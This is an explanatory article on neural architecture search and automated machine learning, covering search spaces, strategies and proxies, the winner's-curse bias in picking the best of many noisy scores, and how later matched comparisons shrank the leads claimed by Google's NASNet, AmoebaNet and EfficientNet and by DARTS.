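# Automated design of neural networks and reward functions: the record of neural architecture search and automated machine learning

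## What is being designed, and how a machine searches for it

Automated machine learning (AutoML) uses computer programs to make design choices that people would otherwise make by hand when building an AI system. Its best-known branch, neural architecture search (NAS), deals with the layout of neural networks. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea back to at least the late 1980s, but it stayed a niche subject until Barret Zoph and Quoc Le released a method based on reinforcement learning in 2016. More than a thousand papers came out in the two years before the survey. Researchers have since applied the same approach to the rules by which networks learn and to the rewards that steer them, and language models now write some of the candidate designs. It is harder than it looks to tell how much this adds to what human designers can do, because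 the comparison is easy to get wrong.

### The choices that somebody has to make

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations containing adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights on example data to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. Someone has to choose nearly everything else before training begins.

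A network's architecture is defined by which operations it contains, how large they are and how they connect. For a network that recognises images, this includes the number of layers, the size of the image patch that each operation covers, and whether a layer's output also skips ahead to later layers.

A hyperparameter is a setting that training itself does not adjust. *Machine Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, uses the word for "anything that we can control in order to affect learning". The standard example is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Training becomes unstable if the rate is too high and slow if it is too low. In this broad sense an architecture is also a set of hyperparameters, and some researchers treat NAS as a special case of hyperparameter search. White and colleagues point out that the two differ in practice, because a learning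 rate is a single number that one can usually vary on its own, whereas an architecture is a graph of connected operations.

The training rule is the formula that turns the network's errors into changes to its weights. Most networks use some form of gradient descent, which works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, then moves the weight a little that way. The learning rate is a number in the formula that scales the size of these moves.

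In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error rather than from right answers. A reward function scores what the agent does, and training raises the total score. For a walking robot, the reward function might add points for forward speed and subtract points for falling over. The behaviour the agent learns is called its policy.

People have normally made these choices without any exact method. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018) observed in their survey *Neural Architecture Search* that human experts had developed most architectures then in use by hand, and called the work time-consuming and error-prone. Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, describe the traditional process as expert intuition plus trial and error. For training rules, however, most engineers take a published one and tune its settings. For reward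 functions, according to *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), a reinforcement learning specialist typically works with someone who knows the task, and must turn that person's preferences and constraints into a formula.

### Two nested loops

A design on paper has no accuracy. Only a trained network does, so a program that wants to compare designs has to train something for each one it considers. The result is two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop takes a design as given and trains a model under it. The outer loop compares the trained models and picks the design whose model scores best. In the notation of White and colleagues:

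$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; L_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(a),\, a\big) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad w^*(a) = \arg\min_{w} \; L_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

The right-hand part is the inner loop, which holds the architecture *a* fixed and searches for the weights *w* with the lowest loss on the training data; *w\*(a)* stands for the weights it finds. The left-hand part is the outer loop, which searches the set 𝒜 of permitted architectures for the one with the lowest validation loss, meaning the loss on examples held back from training. Mathematicians call this nested problem bilevel optimisation.

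The two loops use different data because a large enough network can memorise its training examples, including their errors and accidental patterns. If the outer loop also judged networks by training loss, it would favour those that memorise best. Shukla and colleagues warn that such searches often yield architectures that do poorly on new data.

The formula makes an important simplification by treating *w\*(a)* as a single set of weights. Training starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order. Shukla and colleagues note that one architecture can therefore end up with different weights, and that the theory usually avoids this problem by assuming the set with the lowest validation loss. A real search uses whatever weights its one training run produces.

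The same two loops apply when *a* is a learning rate, a training rule or a reward function. A search over reward functions also needs a separate measure of success in its outer loop, because ranking them by the points they award would favour whichever awarded the most. These searches still require a lot of computation. *RF-Agent* (2026), which presents a system that uses language models to write reward functions, lists repeated policy training among the reasons such methods are slow and expensive.

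### Search space, search strategy and performance estimate

Elsken and colleagues divide any architecture search into a search space, a search strategy and a performance estimate.

The search space 𝒜 is the set of all designs the search can propose. People usually define it, and White and colleagues report that common spaces contain from a few thousand to more than 10<sup>20</sup> designs. A small space built around layouts that already work is quick to search and contains many decent designs, but it builds in much of the designers' own judgement and is unlikely to produce a surprising result. A large space of primitive parts could contain something new but takes much longer to search. A common compromise is to search only for a small block, called a cell, and stack copies of it in a pattern fixed by people. Language models depend less on a predefined space because they can write or change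 architecture code directly, without a list of options to pick from. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports that researchers most often use them to make the changes inside an evolutionary search.

The search strategy decides which design to try next. Random search draws designs at random, tests each and keeps the best. Evolution keeps a population of designs, copies a good one with a small change, such as an added or removed layer, and adds the copy to the population after scoring it. In reinforcement learning, a second network generates descriptions of architectures and receives each trained model's score as its reward. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to predict which untried design is most worth testing. It typically needs far fewer trials than random search, as *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) explains,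 but its trials have to run one after another, whereas random search can run all of its trials at once. Gradient methods run a weighted blend of all the options at each place in the network, adjust the blend by gradient descent, and at the end keep the option with the largest weight.

The performance estimate is the score that the search strategy uses. Training every architecture to get this score is impractical even in a small search space. Suppose a network has 12 layers and each layer can be any of 5 operations, which gives 5<sup>12</sup> = 244,140,625 architectures. If training one takes an hour on one GPU, the type of chip on which most networks train, training them all would take a single GPU roughly 28,000 years and a thousand GPUs 28 years.

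Searches therefore use proxies, which are measurements that take less compute and stand in for the result one cares about. A search may train each candidate for a short time, on part of the data, on smaller images or in a shrunken version of the network. It may also extrapolate from the early part of a learning curve, or start a candidate from the weights of a similar network. With weight sharing, it trains one large network that contains all the candidates. Even with proxies, an exhaustive search is not possible. At one minute per design, the example above would still take about 465 GPU-years, and 10,000 GPU-hours would cover a quarter of one per cent of the space. The search therefore also needs a strategy for choosing which designs to evaluate.

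A proxy score is normally lower than the score after full training. This does no harm if every candidate's score drops by about the same amount, because the search uses only the ranking. But the ranking can change too, since a design that learns fast and then stalls would score very well in a five-minute trial. Elsken and colleagues cite experiments by Zela and colleagues in which the ranking shifted dramatically when the proxy differed too much from full training.

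### Lucky winners

Even an unbiased score can mislead when a search picks the highest of many. Suppose a search has tried 100 equally good designs, and each measured accuracy carries random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. One design will still score highest. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, explains that when judgements are noisy and the items are equally good, the item with the highest score is the one with the largest error.

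The largest of *n* draws from a normal distribution lies on average about (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)<sup>4</sup> standard deviations above the mean, an approximation from the journal article *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. For *n* = 100 this is 2.5, so the winner will look about 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 points better than it is. Longer searches increase this overestimate, but slowly. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give 1.03 standard deviations for the best of 4 and 1.77 for the best of 16.

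Noise of 0.2 points is realistic. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained the same network 500 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices. Accuracy averaged 90.70%, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points, and ranged from 90.14% to 91.41%. On ImageNet, a far larger collection, the spread over 50 seeds was about half a point. Picard remarks that computer-vision researchers widely regard a half-point gain on ImageNet as significant.

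Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, tested whether some random seeds are better than others by scoring many runs of the same network on two halves of the CIFAR-10 test set, each with 5,000 images. The average run reached 94.42% accuracy on the full test set, and the best seeds passed 95%, apparently making over a tenth fewer errors. But seeds that did well on one half did no better on average on the other. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that the correlation was 3.1%.

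Candidates in a real search do differ in quality, so the winner's lead is usually part merit and part luck. If the true quality of the 100 designs also varied with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, Arbuzov's model would put the winner's score about 0.7 points above the average design, and half of that lead would be real. The search would still be worthwhile, but the score would exaggerate the improvement. But Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalyzed records from several large hyperparameter studies and found that in about 10% of cases the selected setting did worse on new data than the default or the first one tried.

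Testing candidates on more items makes the winner's score less inflated. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scored best. When the models chose using 16 test items, the final score exceeded accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 percentage points; with 256 items, it did so by 1 to 5 points. Testing every candidate on the same items also helps. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, compared eight configurations of one language model with a budget of 64 exam questions. When each configuration got its own eight questions, the reported best score was about 19 points too high. When all eight shared the same 64 questions, it was about 3 points too high, because each configuration answered more questions and an unusually easy question raised all the scores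 together.

### What a fair claim to have beaten human designers requires

The first requirement is a matched comparison, in which the machine's design and the human design get the same data, compute and training recipe. Comparisons most easily go wrong on the recipe, because recipes improve every year and new architectures tend to be trained with the latest one. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Within one popular search space, a better recipe, including longer training and a wider network, added 3 points of accuracy, while choosing the best architecture added less than 1. A machine-made network trained with a newer recipe could therefore beat an older human-designed one even if its architecture were no better.

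A search method should also be compared with a random-search baseline, which is the best design found by drawing at random from the same space, with the same budget and scoring method. If random search does as well as the elaborate method, the credit belongs to the people who designed the space. Lindauer and Hutter also recommend scoring a single random draw, to show how good an average member of the space is, and repeating every search with several seeds, because a search can get lucky just as a network can. Baselines and checks against luck are also needed when language models do the searching. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) gave plain repeated sampling the same $20 per problem as an evolutionary system. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) redrew its comparison of search methods without each method's luckiest runs, because a few such runs can set the top score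 and hide the typical trend.

Finally, the winning design needs to be tested on data that the search never used. A search can legitimately choose a design by its validation score, but that score is then a biased measure of how good the design is. Lindauer and Hutter recommend using the test set only for the final report. Testing on fresh data removes the bias, but the result is still noisy. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the starting and final versions on 64 unused items gave the right gain on average, but a single estimate was typically off by about 6 points. Confirming a half-point lead therefore takes a much larger test set or many repeated runs.

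## Google's searches for image-recognition networks, 2016 to 2019

The modern series of architecture searches began at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, where Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one neural network to write out the layouts of others. Four more searches followed there by 2019. All five looked for convolutional networks, then the standard type of image classifier. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image or the output of an earlier layer, and computes one number at each position. The number of filters in a layer is its width, and the number of layers is the network's depth. Several of the resulting networks set accuracy records, which later models have passed. From 2020 other researchers, some of them from the same group, tested how much of this success came from the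 architectures themselves, and found it was less than the headline results had suggested.

### A controller rewarded for accuracy

The network that writes the layouts, called the controller, generates them one symbol at a time, much as a language model generates text. For each layer, it picks a filter height and a filter width, each 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, the number of filters, which can be 24, 36, 48 or 64, and which earlier layers feed into the new one. It draws each choice at random, with probabilities that depend on its earlier choices. The filter settings give 64 combinations per layer, so a 15-layer network has about 10<sup>27</sup> possible layouts before counting the connections.

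The system then builds the network and trains it on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for 50 epochs (passes through the data). After each epoch, it measures the network's accuracy on 5,000 other images. The controller's reward is the highest of the last five accuracies, cubed. Cubing widens the differences between good networks, so an improvement from 90% to 95% raises the reward from 0.73 to 0.86.

Ordinary gradient descent cannot train the controller, because no gradient runs from a finished network's accuracy back to the controller's weights. Zoph and Le used REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992, which estimates the gradient from samples:

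$$\nabla_\theta J \;\approx\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log P(a_t \mid a_{t-1},\dots,a_1;\theta)\,(R_k - b)$$

Here *θ* is the controller's weights and *J* is its expected reward. The controller has produced *m* architectures with *T* choices each; *a<sub>t</sub>* is the choice at step *t*, *R<sub>k</sub>* is the reward of architecture *k*, and *b* is a moving average of earlier results. Moving the weights along the gradient of log *P* makes a choice more likely. If an architecture scores above the average, *R<sub>k</sub>* − *b* is positive and the controller becomes more likely to repeat every choice in it, and less likely if the score is below average. The rule gives every choice in an architecture the same credit, including those that had no effect or did harm, so the useful choices can be identified only by averaging over many architectures. This is one reason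 the method needs so many trained networks.

The search trained 12,800 architectures, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017), a later paper from the same group, says the search took 28 days, which makes 22,400 GPU-days, but White and colleagues say it took two weeks.

The best network found by the search misclassified 3.65% of the CIFAR-10 test images. The strongest human design of the day was DenseNet, in which each layer receives the output of many earlier ones. One version of it had an error of 3.74%, and a newer one 3.46%. The search's lead of 0.09 points over the older version is nine images out of 10,000, less than half the standard deviation between random seeds that Picard later measured on another network. The comparison was otherwise fairly careful. Zoph and Le trained their candidates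 with DenseNet's settings and used the test set once, although they also tuned the winner's learning rate and a few other settings.

People also did more of the design work than the headline suggests. The first search produced a 15-layer network with an error of 5.50%. Zoph and Le then allowed pooling layers, which shrink the image, at two fixed positions, and had each of the controller's layer choices stand for a block of three layers. These changes cut the error to 4.47%, and adding 40 filters to every layer by hand cut it to 3.65%. In the 15-layer network, removing all the skip connections raised the error to 7.97%, but connecting every layer to every other raised it only to 5.56%. Skip connections clearly helped, but people had already invented them, and the controller's particular selection of them made little difference.

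### Searching for a single cell

Training thousands of candidates on ImageNet, with its 1.2 million training images, would have taken far more computation than on CIFAR-10, so Zoph and colleagues searched for cells on CIFAR-10 and stacked copies of them into the ImageNet network, NASNet. They chose the template themselves, along with the number of copies and their width. The template contains normal cells, which keep the image's height and width, and reduction cells, which halve them.

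The search designed the two cells. Each cell receives the outputs of the two cells before it and consists of five blocks. In each block, the controller picks two inputs, an operation to apply to each, and whether to add the results or place them side by side. Later blocks can use the result as an input. These choices total fifty across the two cells and define the whole network, however many copies of the cells it contains. The controller chose from 13 operations that Zoph and colleagues had collected because they were common in published networks, so the search could combine existing operations in new ways but could not invent new ones.

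The controller generated 20,000 pairs of cells, and the system trained each in a small network for 20 epochs, then trained the best 250 fully. The search ran on 500 GPUs for four days, a total of 2,000 GPU-days, or 2.4 GPU-hours per candidate. The 2016 search used about 42 GPU-hours per candidate if it lasted 28 days. Newer GPUs explain part of the reduction, and Zoph and colleagues estimated a sevenfold gain in efficiency after allowing for them.

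The largest NASNet reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 81.5% for the best published human design. SENet, an unpublished human design, had also reached 82.7%, but NASNet needed fewer multiply-add operations per image, 23.8 billion instead of 42.3 billion. NASNet was also trained with a new technique that randomly switches off paths through the cells, more often as training goes on. Zoph and colleagues wrote that this improved their results significantly, though a later Google team put its contribution on ImageNet at only 0.3 points.

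In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) kept NASNet's search space but replaced the controller with evolution, so that any difference in the outcome would come from the search strategy. The search starts with a population of 100 random architectures. In each cycle it draws 25 of them at random, copies the most accurate one with a random change to an operation or an input, adds the copy to the population, and discards the oldest member.

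Evolutionary searches more commonly discard the worst member of the sample, so an architecture that scored well by luck can stay in the population for a long time and produce many descendants. Ageing evolution discards the oldest member, so every member soon disappears, and an architecture can persist only through copies that do well when retrained. Real and colleagues offered this explanation as a conjecture and tested it in an artificial search space where noise in the scores was the only difficulty. Ageing evolution did better in that space than the more common method.

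They then ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each on CIFAR-10, with 20,000 models per run and the same training code. Evolution led at first, reaching half of its final gain in roughly half the time reinforcement learning took. The two ended up about equally accurate, and both beat random search, but the evolved networks needed less computation than those from reinforcement learning. Each run used 450 GPUs for about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days on older chips than NASNet's. The 15 runs together took about 130 GPU-years, so few groups could have repeated the experiment. According to White and colleagues, a later method, ENAS, sped up the scoring of candidate networks by sharing weights among them.

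The best evolved network, AmoebaNet-A, reached 82.8% accuracy on ImageNet, 0.1 points more than NASNet at about the same size. Real and colleagues then widened it until they ran out of memory. The larger version had 469 million weights, more than five times as many, and set a record of 83.9%. Enlarging the network by hand had thus added 1.1 points, far more than changing the search strategy had.

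### Phones, and a rule for making networks bigger

Accuracy is not the only thing that matters on a phone, where a network also has to be fast. Earlier searches had used the number of operations as a proxy for speed. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *MnasNet*, showed how badly this could mislead: a small NASNet and MobileNet, a hand-designed phone network, needed almost the same number of operations, but NASNet took 183 milliseconds per image and MobileNet 113. Their search therefore ran every candidate on a real Pixel phone. The reward for a model *m* was

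$$\text{ACC}(m) \times \left[\frac{\text{LAT}(m)}{T}\right]^{-0.07}$$

where ACC is accuracy, LAT is the measured time and *T* is a target of 75 milliseconds. The exponent came from a rule of thumb that a network twice as slow was usually about 5% more accurate in relative terms. With −0.07, two such networks get the same reward, since 1.05 × 2<sup>−0.07</sup> ≈ 1.

The search space was a set of variations on MobileNetV2, an improved version of MobileNet. The search could add or remove one layer in each block, make the block a quarter wider or narrower, and choose among a few operations. Unlike NASNet, it could use different layers in different parts of the network. It trained about 8,000 models directly on ImageNet for five epochs each, which took 64 of Google's TPU chips 4.5 days, or 288 TPU-days. The main network reached 75.2% accuracy in 78 milliseconds, compared with 72.0% in 75 milliseconds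 for MobileNetV2. Tan, Chen and colleagues also ran the search without squeeze-and-excitation, a human-designed operation that MobileNetV2 lacked. It still found a network with 74.5% accuracy, so most of the lead came from how the search had arranged the familiar parts.

Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, reused MnasNet's search space to design a general-purpose network. They replaced measured running time in the reward with the number of operations, because they were not designing for a particular device. The search produced a small network, EfficientNet-B0, with an ImageNet accuracy of 77.1%. They do not report how much computation the search took. The nearest available figure is the 288 TPU-days for MnasNet.

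Seven larger versions, B1 to B7, came from a formula that Tan and Le wrote themselves. People had usually enlarged a network by adding layers, widening them or feeding in larger images. Tan and Le did all three together:

$$\text{depth} = \alpha^{\phi}, \qquad \text{width} = \beta^{\phi}, \qquad \text{image size} = \gamma^{\phi}, \qquad \text{with } \alpha\,\beta^2\,\gamma^2 \approx 2$$

These are multipliers on B0's dimensions. Doubling the depth doubles the computation, but doubling the width or the image's side length quadruples it, which is why the constraint squares *β* and *γ*. Under this constraint, each increase of *φ* by 1 roughly doubles the total computation. A small grid search around B0 gave *α* = 1.2, *β* = 1.1 and *γ* = 1.15. Tan and Le kept these values for all the larger networks because repeating the search at full size would have taken too much computation.

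EfficientNet-B7 reached 84.3% accuracy on ImageNet with 66 million weights. The previous record holder, an enlarged AmoebaNet, had the same accuracy with 557 million, so by 2019 searched networks were mainly competing with each other. EfficientNet-B4 was 0.2 points more accurate than SENet, still the best hand-designed network in Tan and Le's comparison, and used a tenth of the operations.

The scaling formula accounts for much of this. Enlarging B0 to about 1.8 billion operations with the formula gave 81.1% accuracy, while changing only depth, width or image size gave at most 79.1%. The formula also helped ResNet-50, a 50-layer version of a widely used human design from 2015, but beat the best single change by only 0.7 points. The training recipe was also new. Tan and Le credited their gains to architecture, scaling and training settings together, and did not measure how much each contributed.

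### How much of the lead was architecture

Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Network Design Spaces*, retrained the EfficientNets to find out. They worked at Facebook AI Research and had developed a rival family, RegNet, by a method partway between hand design and search. They sampled 500 networks at a time from a space of about 10<sup>18</sup>, trained each for ten epochs and looked for what the good ones had in common. Then they restricted the space accordingly and sampled again. In the end they had a simple rule in which width grows in a straight line with depth:

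$$u_j = w_0 + w_a \cdot j$$

Here *u<sub>j</sub>* is the width of block *j*, *w*<sub>0</sub> the starting width and *w<sub>a</sub>* the slope. A rounding step then gives neighbouring blocks equal widths. The rule and a few other settings leave about 300 million possible networks, and enough of them are good that each final model was the best of only 25 random draws. Random search still picked the network, but people had worked out a principle that they could understand and reuse.

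Radosavovic and colleagues trained both families in the same way, for 100 epochs and with almost none of the usual measures against memorising the training images. They also tested the networks on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs that other researchers had collected by ImageNet's original procedure. The table gives accuracies in per cent and EfficientNet's leads, in percentage points, over a RegNet with roughly the same number of operations.

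| EfficientNet | Its original recipe | Plain recipe | RegNet, plain recipe | Lead on ImageNet | Lead on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.1 | 75.1 | 74.1 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| B1 | 79.1 | 75.9 | 75.5 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| B2 | 80.1 | 76.6 | 76.3 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| B3 | 81.6 | 77.5 | 78.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B4 | 82.9 | 78.8 | 79.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| B5 | 83.6 | 78.5 | 79.9 | −1.4 | −0.2 |

The original training recipe raised the accuracy of the smallest EfficientNet by 2 points and that of the largest one tested by about 5. When both families were trained the same way, EfficientNet was ahead only among small networks. RegNet's lead among the largest networks nearly vanished on the new photographs, perhaps because its designers had made their choices using the older ones. The larger RegNets also ran up to five times as fast as EfficientNets on GPUs, an advantage that did not depend on the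 test set.

Both families were trained with the same recipe, but that recipe may have favored RegNet. Under it, B5 did slightly worse than B4 despite using more than twice the computation to run, which suggests that large EfficientNets need the training measures that the plain recipe left out. RegNet's designers had chosen their rule by observing networks trained under a similarly plain recipe.

Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), including Zoph, avoided this problem in *Revisiting ResNets* by updating ResNet, an older human design, with modern training methods closely modelled on EfficientNet's. Training changes alone raised the accuracy of a 200-layer ResNet from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small architectural changes already in common use raised it to 83.4%, so training accounted for about three quarters of the improvement. After rescaling, a 350-layer version equalled EfficientNet-B6 at 84.0%,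 and a 420-layer version came within 0.3 points of B7. At similar accuracy, these ResNets were 1.7 to 2.7 times faster than EfficientNets on TPUs.

They were faster even though they did more arithmetic. The network that equalled B6 needed 1.8 times as many operations, but B6 took 2.7 times as long per training step. EfficientNets save arithmetic with depthwise convolutions, which apply each filter to only one channel of the input, but they also produce large intermediate results. On a fast chip, moving these results through memory takes longer than the arithmetic. Tan and Le's reward counted operations, so it did not penalize the time spent moving data.

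Bello and colleagues also criticized EfficientNet's scaling formula. They trained ResNets over a grid of widths, depths and image sizes for the full 350 epochs, and found that the best way to enlarge a network depended on how long it was trained. Widening worked best in 10-epoch trials and deepening in full-length ones. A rule derived from one small network could therefore fail for large ones, and EfficientNet's rule made the images too large. Smaller images improved the EfficientNets' trade-off between speed and accuracy, but the ResNets' was still better.

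In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) ran a still simpler test. They updated ResNet-50's training without changing its architecture, and it reached 80.4%. Tan and Le had compared EfficientNet-B4 with a ResNet-50 at 76.3% and reported a lead of 6.7 points at a similar number of operations. Against the retrained ResNet-50, the lead would have been 2.6 points. Radosavovic and colleagues found a similar lead of 2.0 points when they trained both networks with their plain recipe. Architecture and scaling together therefore explain roughly a third of the original lead, and the training recipe explains the rest. The search accounts for only part of that third, because B4's size and larger input images come from the scaling formula.

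The cell-based networks' lead shrank even more at phone size. A RegNet trained with the plain recipe reached 75.5% accuracy with about 600 million operations. At that size, NASNet had reached 74.0% and the best AmoebaNet 75.7%, and most phone networks of the time benefited from longer training and extra techniques.

### After the convolutional records

Large image classifiers then moved to a different human design, the Vision Transformer. It cuts an image into patches and uses attention, a mechanism from language models, to let every patch draw on information from every other. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, wrote that it had quickly replaced convolutional networks as the most accurate image classifier. They built ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, by hand from standard parts. It reached 87.8% on ImageNet and competed well with Transformers in accuracy and scalability.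 Its score was 3.5 points above EfficientNet-B7's, though with different training. The result shows that hand design could still improve convolutional networks. It does not show how much of EfficientNet's lead came from its architecture, because Liu and colleagues were comparing ConvNeXt with Transformers. Architecture search has meanwhile been extended to Transformers, including those in language models.

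The case for search is strongest on small devices. In the matched comparison with RegNet, the smallest EfficientNet stayed about one point ahead on both sets of photographs, although it was slower on a GPU. Bello and colleagues, who otherwise favoured simple networks, expected designers to develop future architectures together with the hardware, particularly for phones. A phone network has to run within a time limit on a known chip, and a search can measure the running time of thousands of candidates directly. It can also train networks this small on the real task, as the MnasNet search did, so it does not need a scaling rule to turn a small winner into a large network.

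## DARTS, and the finding that random search did about as well

Google's early searches trained every candidate network separately and then discarded its weights, which took thousands of GPU-days. Two methods from 2018, ENAS and DARTS, needed only a few GPU-days or less because all their candidates shared one set of weights. This made it practical for other groups to check the results. In 2019 they found that random search, with the same shortcuts and a similar amount of computation, matched or nearly matched the new methods. Later experiments have found that directed search clearly beats random search on some problems but not on others.

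### One set of weights for every candidate

*Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, which treats every architecture in the search space as part of one large graph. The graph contains every permitted operation at every position, and each operation has its own weights. Picking an architecture means switching on some of the operations. Two architectures with the same convolution in the same place share its weights, so training one also changes the other.

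The search alternates between two phases. In the first, a controller like Zoph and Le's samples a new architecture for each small batch of training images, and gradient descent updates the weights that architecture uses. In the second, the shared weights stay fixed while the controller learns by REINFORCE, with accuracy on a batch of validation images as its reward. Scoring a candidate therefore takes one quick test instead of a training run. At the end, the controller samples several architectures, and only the best-scoring one gets its own full training run.

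In a cell-based space similar to NASNet's, the search took 11.5 hours on one GPU. The resulting network misclassified 2.89% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 2.65% for NASNet. To check whether this accuracy came from the search or the search space, Pham and colleagues also trained one randomly drawn pair of cells, which had an error of 6.77%, against 3.54% for the ENAS cells under the same training. But a single draw gives only a rough idea of how good a typical design is.

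### Choosing operations by gradient descent

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, did without a controller. The name stands for differentiable architecture search. A DARTS cell consists of nodes, each holding an intermediate result, and connections between them. An ordinary cell has one operation on each connection. During the search, DARTS runs all the candidate operations on every connection and blends their outputs:

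$$\bar{o}^{(i,j)}(x) = \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \frac{\exp\big(\alpha_o^{(i,j)}\big)}{\sum_{o' \in \mathcal{O}} \exp\big(\alpha_{o'}^{(i,j)}\big)}\; o(x)$$

Here *x* is the output of node *i*, on its way to node *j*, and 𝒪 is the set of eight options: four convolutions, two kinds of pooling, a skip connection that passes *x* on unchanged, and "zero", which means no connection. Each option has an adjustable number *α*. The fraction, known as a softmax, turns these numbers into positive mixing weights that add up to 1. Each cell has 14 connections, so the normal cell and the reduction cell together have 224 values of *α*, which encode a choice among about 10<sup>18</sup> possible architectures.

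The blend changes smoothly with *α*, so gradient descent can adjust it. The problem is the same pair of nested loops as in any architecture search, with *α* in the outer loop and the network's weights *w* in the inner one. An exact solution would require training the weights to completion after every small change in *α*. DARTS makes do with a single trial step of training, and repeats two updates:

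$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \eta_\alpha \nabla_\alpha L_{\text{val}}\big(w - \xi \nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha),\; \alpha\big)$$

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta_w \nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha)$$

The *η*s are learning rates and *ξ* is the size of the trial step. The upper formula moves *α* in the direction that lowers the validation loss after the weights take one trial step. Setting *ξ* to zero skips the trial step and makes the search faster, but the final error on CIFAR-10 was 3.00%, compared with 2.76% when the trial step was included.

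DARTS computes the training loss on half of the training images and the validation loss on the other half. When Liu and colleagues instead optimised *α* and *w* together on all the images, the error rose to 4.16%, worse than their random search. They suspected that *α* had overfitted the training data.

### From a blend to a network

After 50 epochs the cell is still a blend, so DARTS converts it to an ordinary one. For each node, it finds the option other than zero with the largest mixing weight on each incoming connection, then keeps the two connections where that weight is largest. Suppose a node has three incoming connections with only four options each. On connection A, the *α* values 0.37, 0.30, 0.18 and 0 give the mixing weights in the first row.

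| Connection | 3×3 convolution | 5×5 convolution | Skip | Zero | Strongest option except zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 3×3 convolution, 0.29 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.27 | Skip, 0.31 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.28 | Skip, 0.25 |

DARTS keeps the 3×3 convolution on A and the skip connection on B, and drops C. The two convolutions on B had a combined weight of 0.42, more than the skip connection, but each had less than the skip connection on its own. The two surviving options made up only 0.60 of the total weight of 3, so the final cell lacks four fifths of the blend the search was optimising. Liu and colleagues named this mismatch as a possible weakness. They discard the weights from the search and train the rounded network from scratch.

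Each DARTS search took one day on one GPU. Liu and colleagues ran four, trained the four resulting cells briefly and kept the best, which brought the total to about five GPU-days. NASNet had taken 2,000 GPU-days and AmoebaNet 3,150, so the reduction in computing time was roughly 400-fold to 630-fold. On CIFAR-10, the DARTS cell had an average error of 2.76% over ten training runs. With the same training, the NASNet cell had an error of 2.83% and the AmoebaNet-A cell 3.12%. On ImageNet, at a size suitable for phones, the DARTS cell had an error of 26.7%, compared with 26.0% for NASNet and 24.3% for the best AmoebaNet cell.

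Liu and colleagues also ran a random search, which trained 24 random designs for 100 epochs each and kept the best, with an error of 3.29%. They called this result competitive and took it as a sign of how much the design of the search space matters, but DARTS's error was still 0.53 percentage points lower.

### Unreliable rankings and too many skip connections

Weight sharing saves time only if the shared weights put the candidates in roughly the right order. There is reason to doubt this, since a convolution's weights have to suit every network that contains it, and may suit some much better than others. Researchers usually measure the agreement between two rankings of *n* items with Kendall's *τ*:

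$$\tau = \frac{N_c - N_d}{\tfrac{1}{2}n(n-1)}$$

*N<sub>c</sub>* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and *N<sub>d</sub>* is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give a *τ* of 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + *τ*)/2.

*SGAS* (2019) compared how DARTS ranked cells during the search with how they ranked after full training. Without the trial step, *τ* was 0.16, so DARTS put 58% of pairs in the right order. With the trial step, *τ* was −0.29, so it ordered only about 36% of pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. Liu and colleagues had found their best cell using the version with the trial step, so some of that version's success may have come from the search space and from training four finished cells before choosing one.

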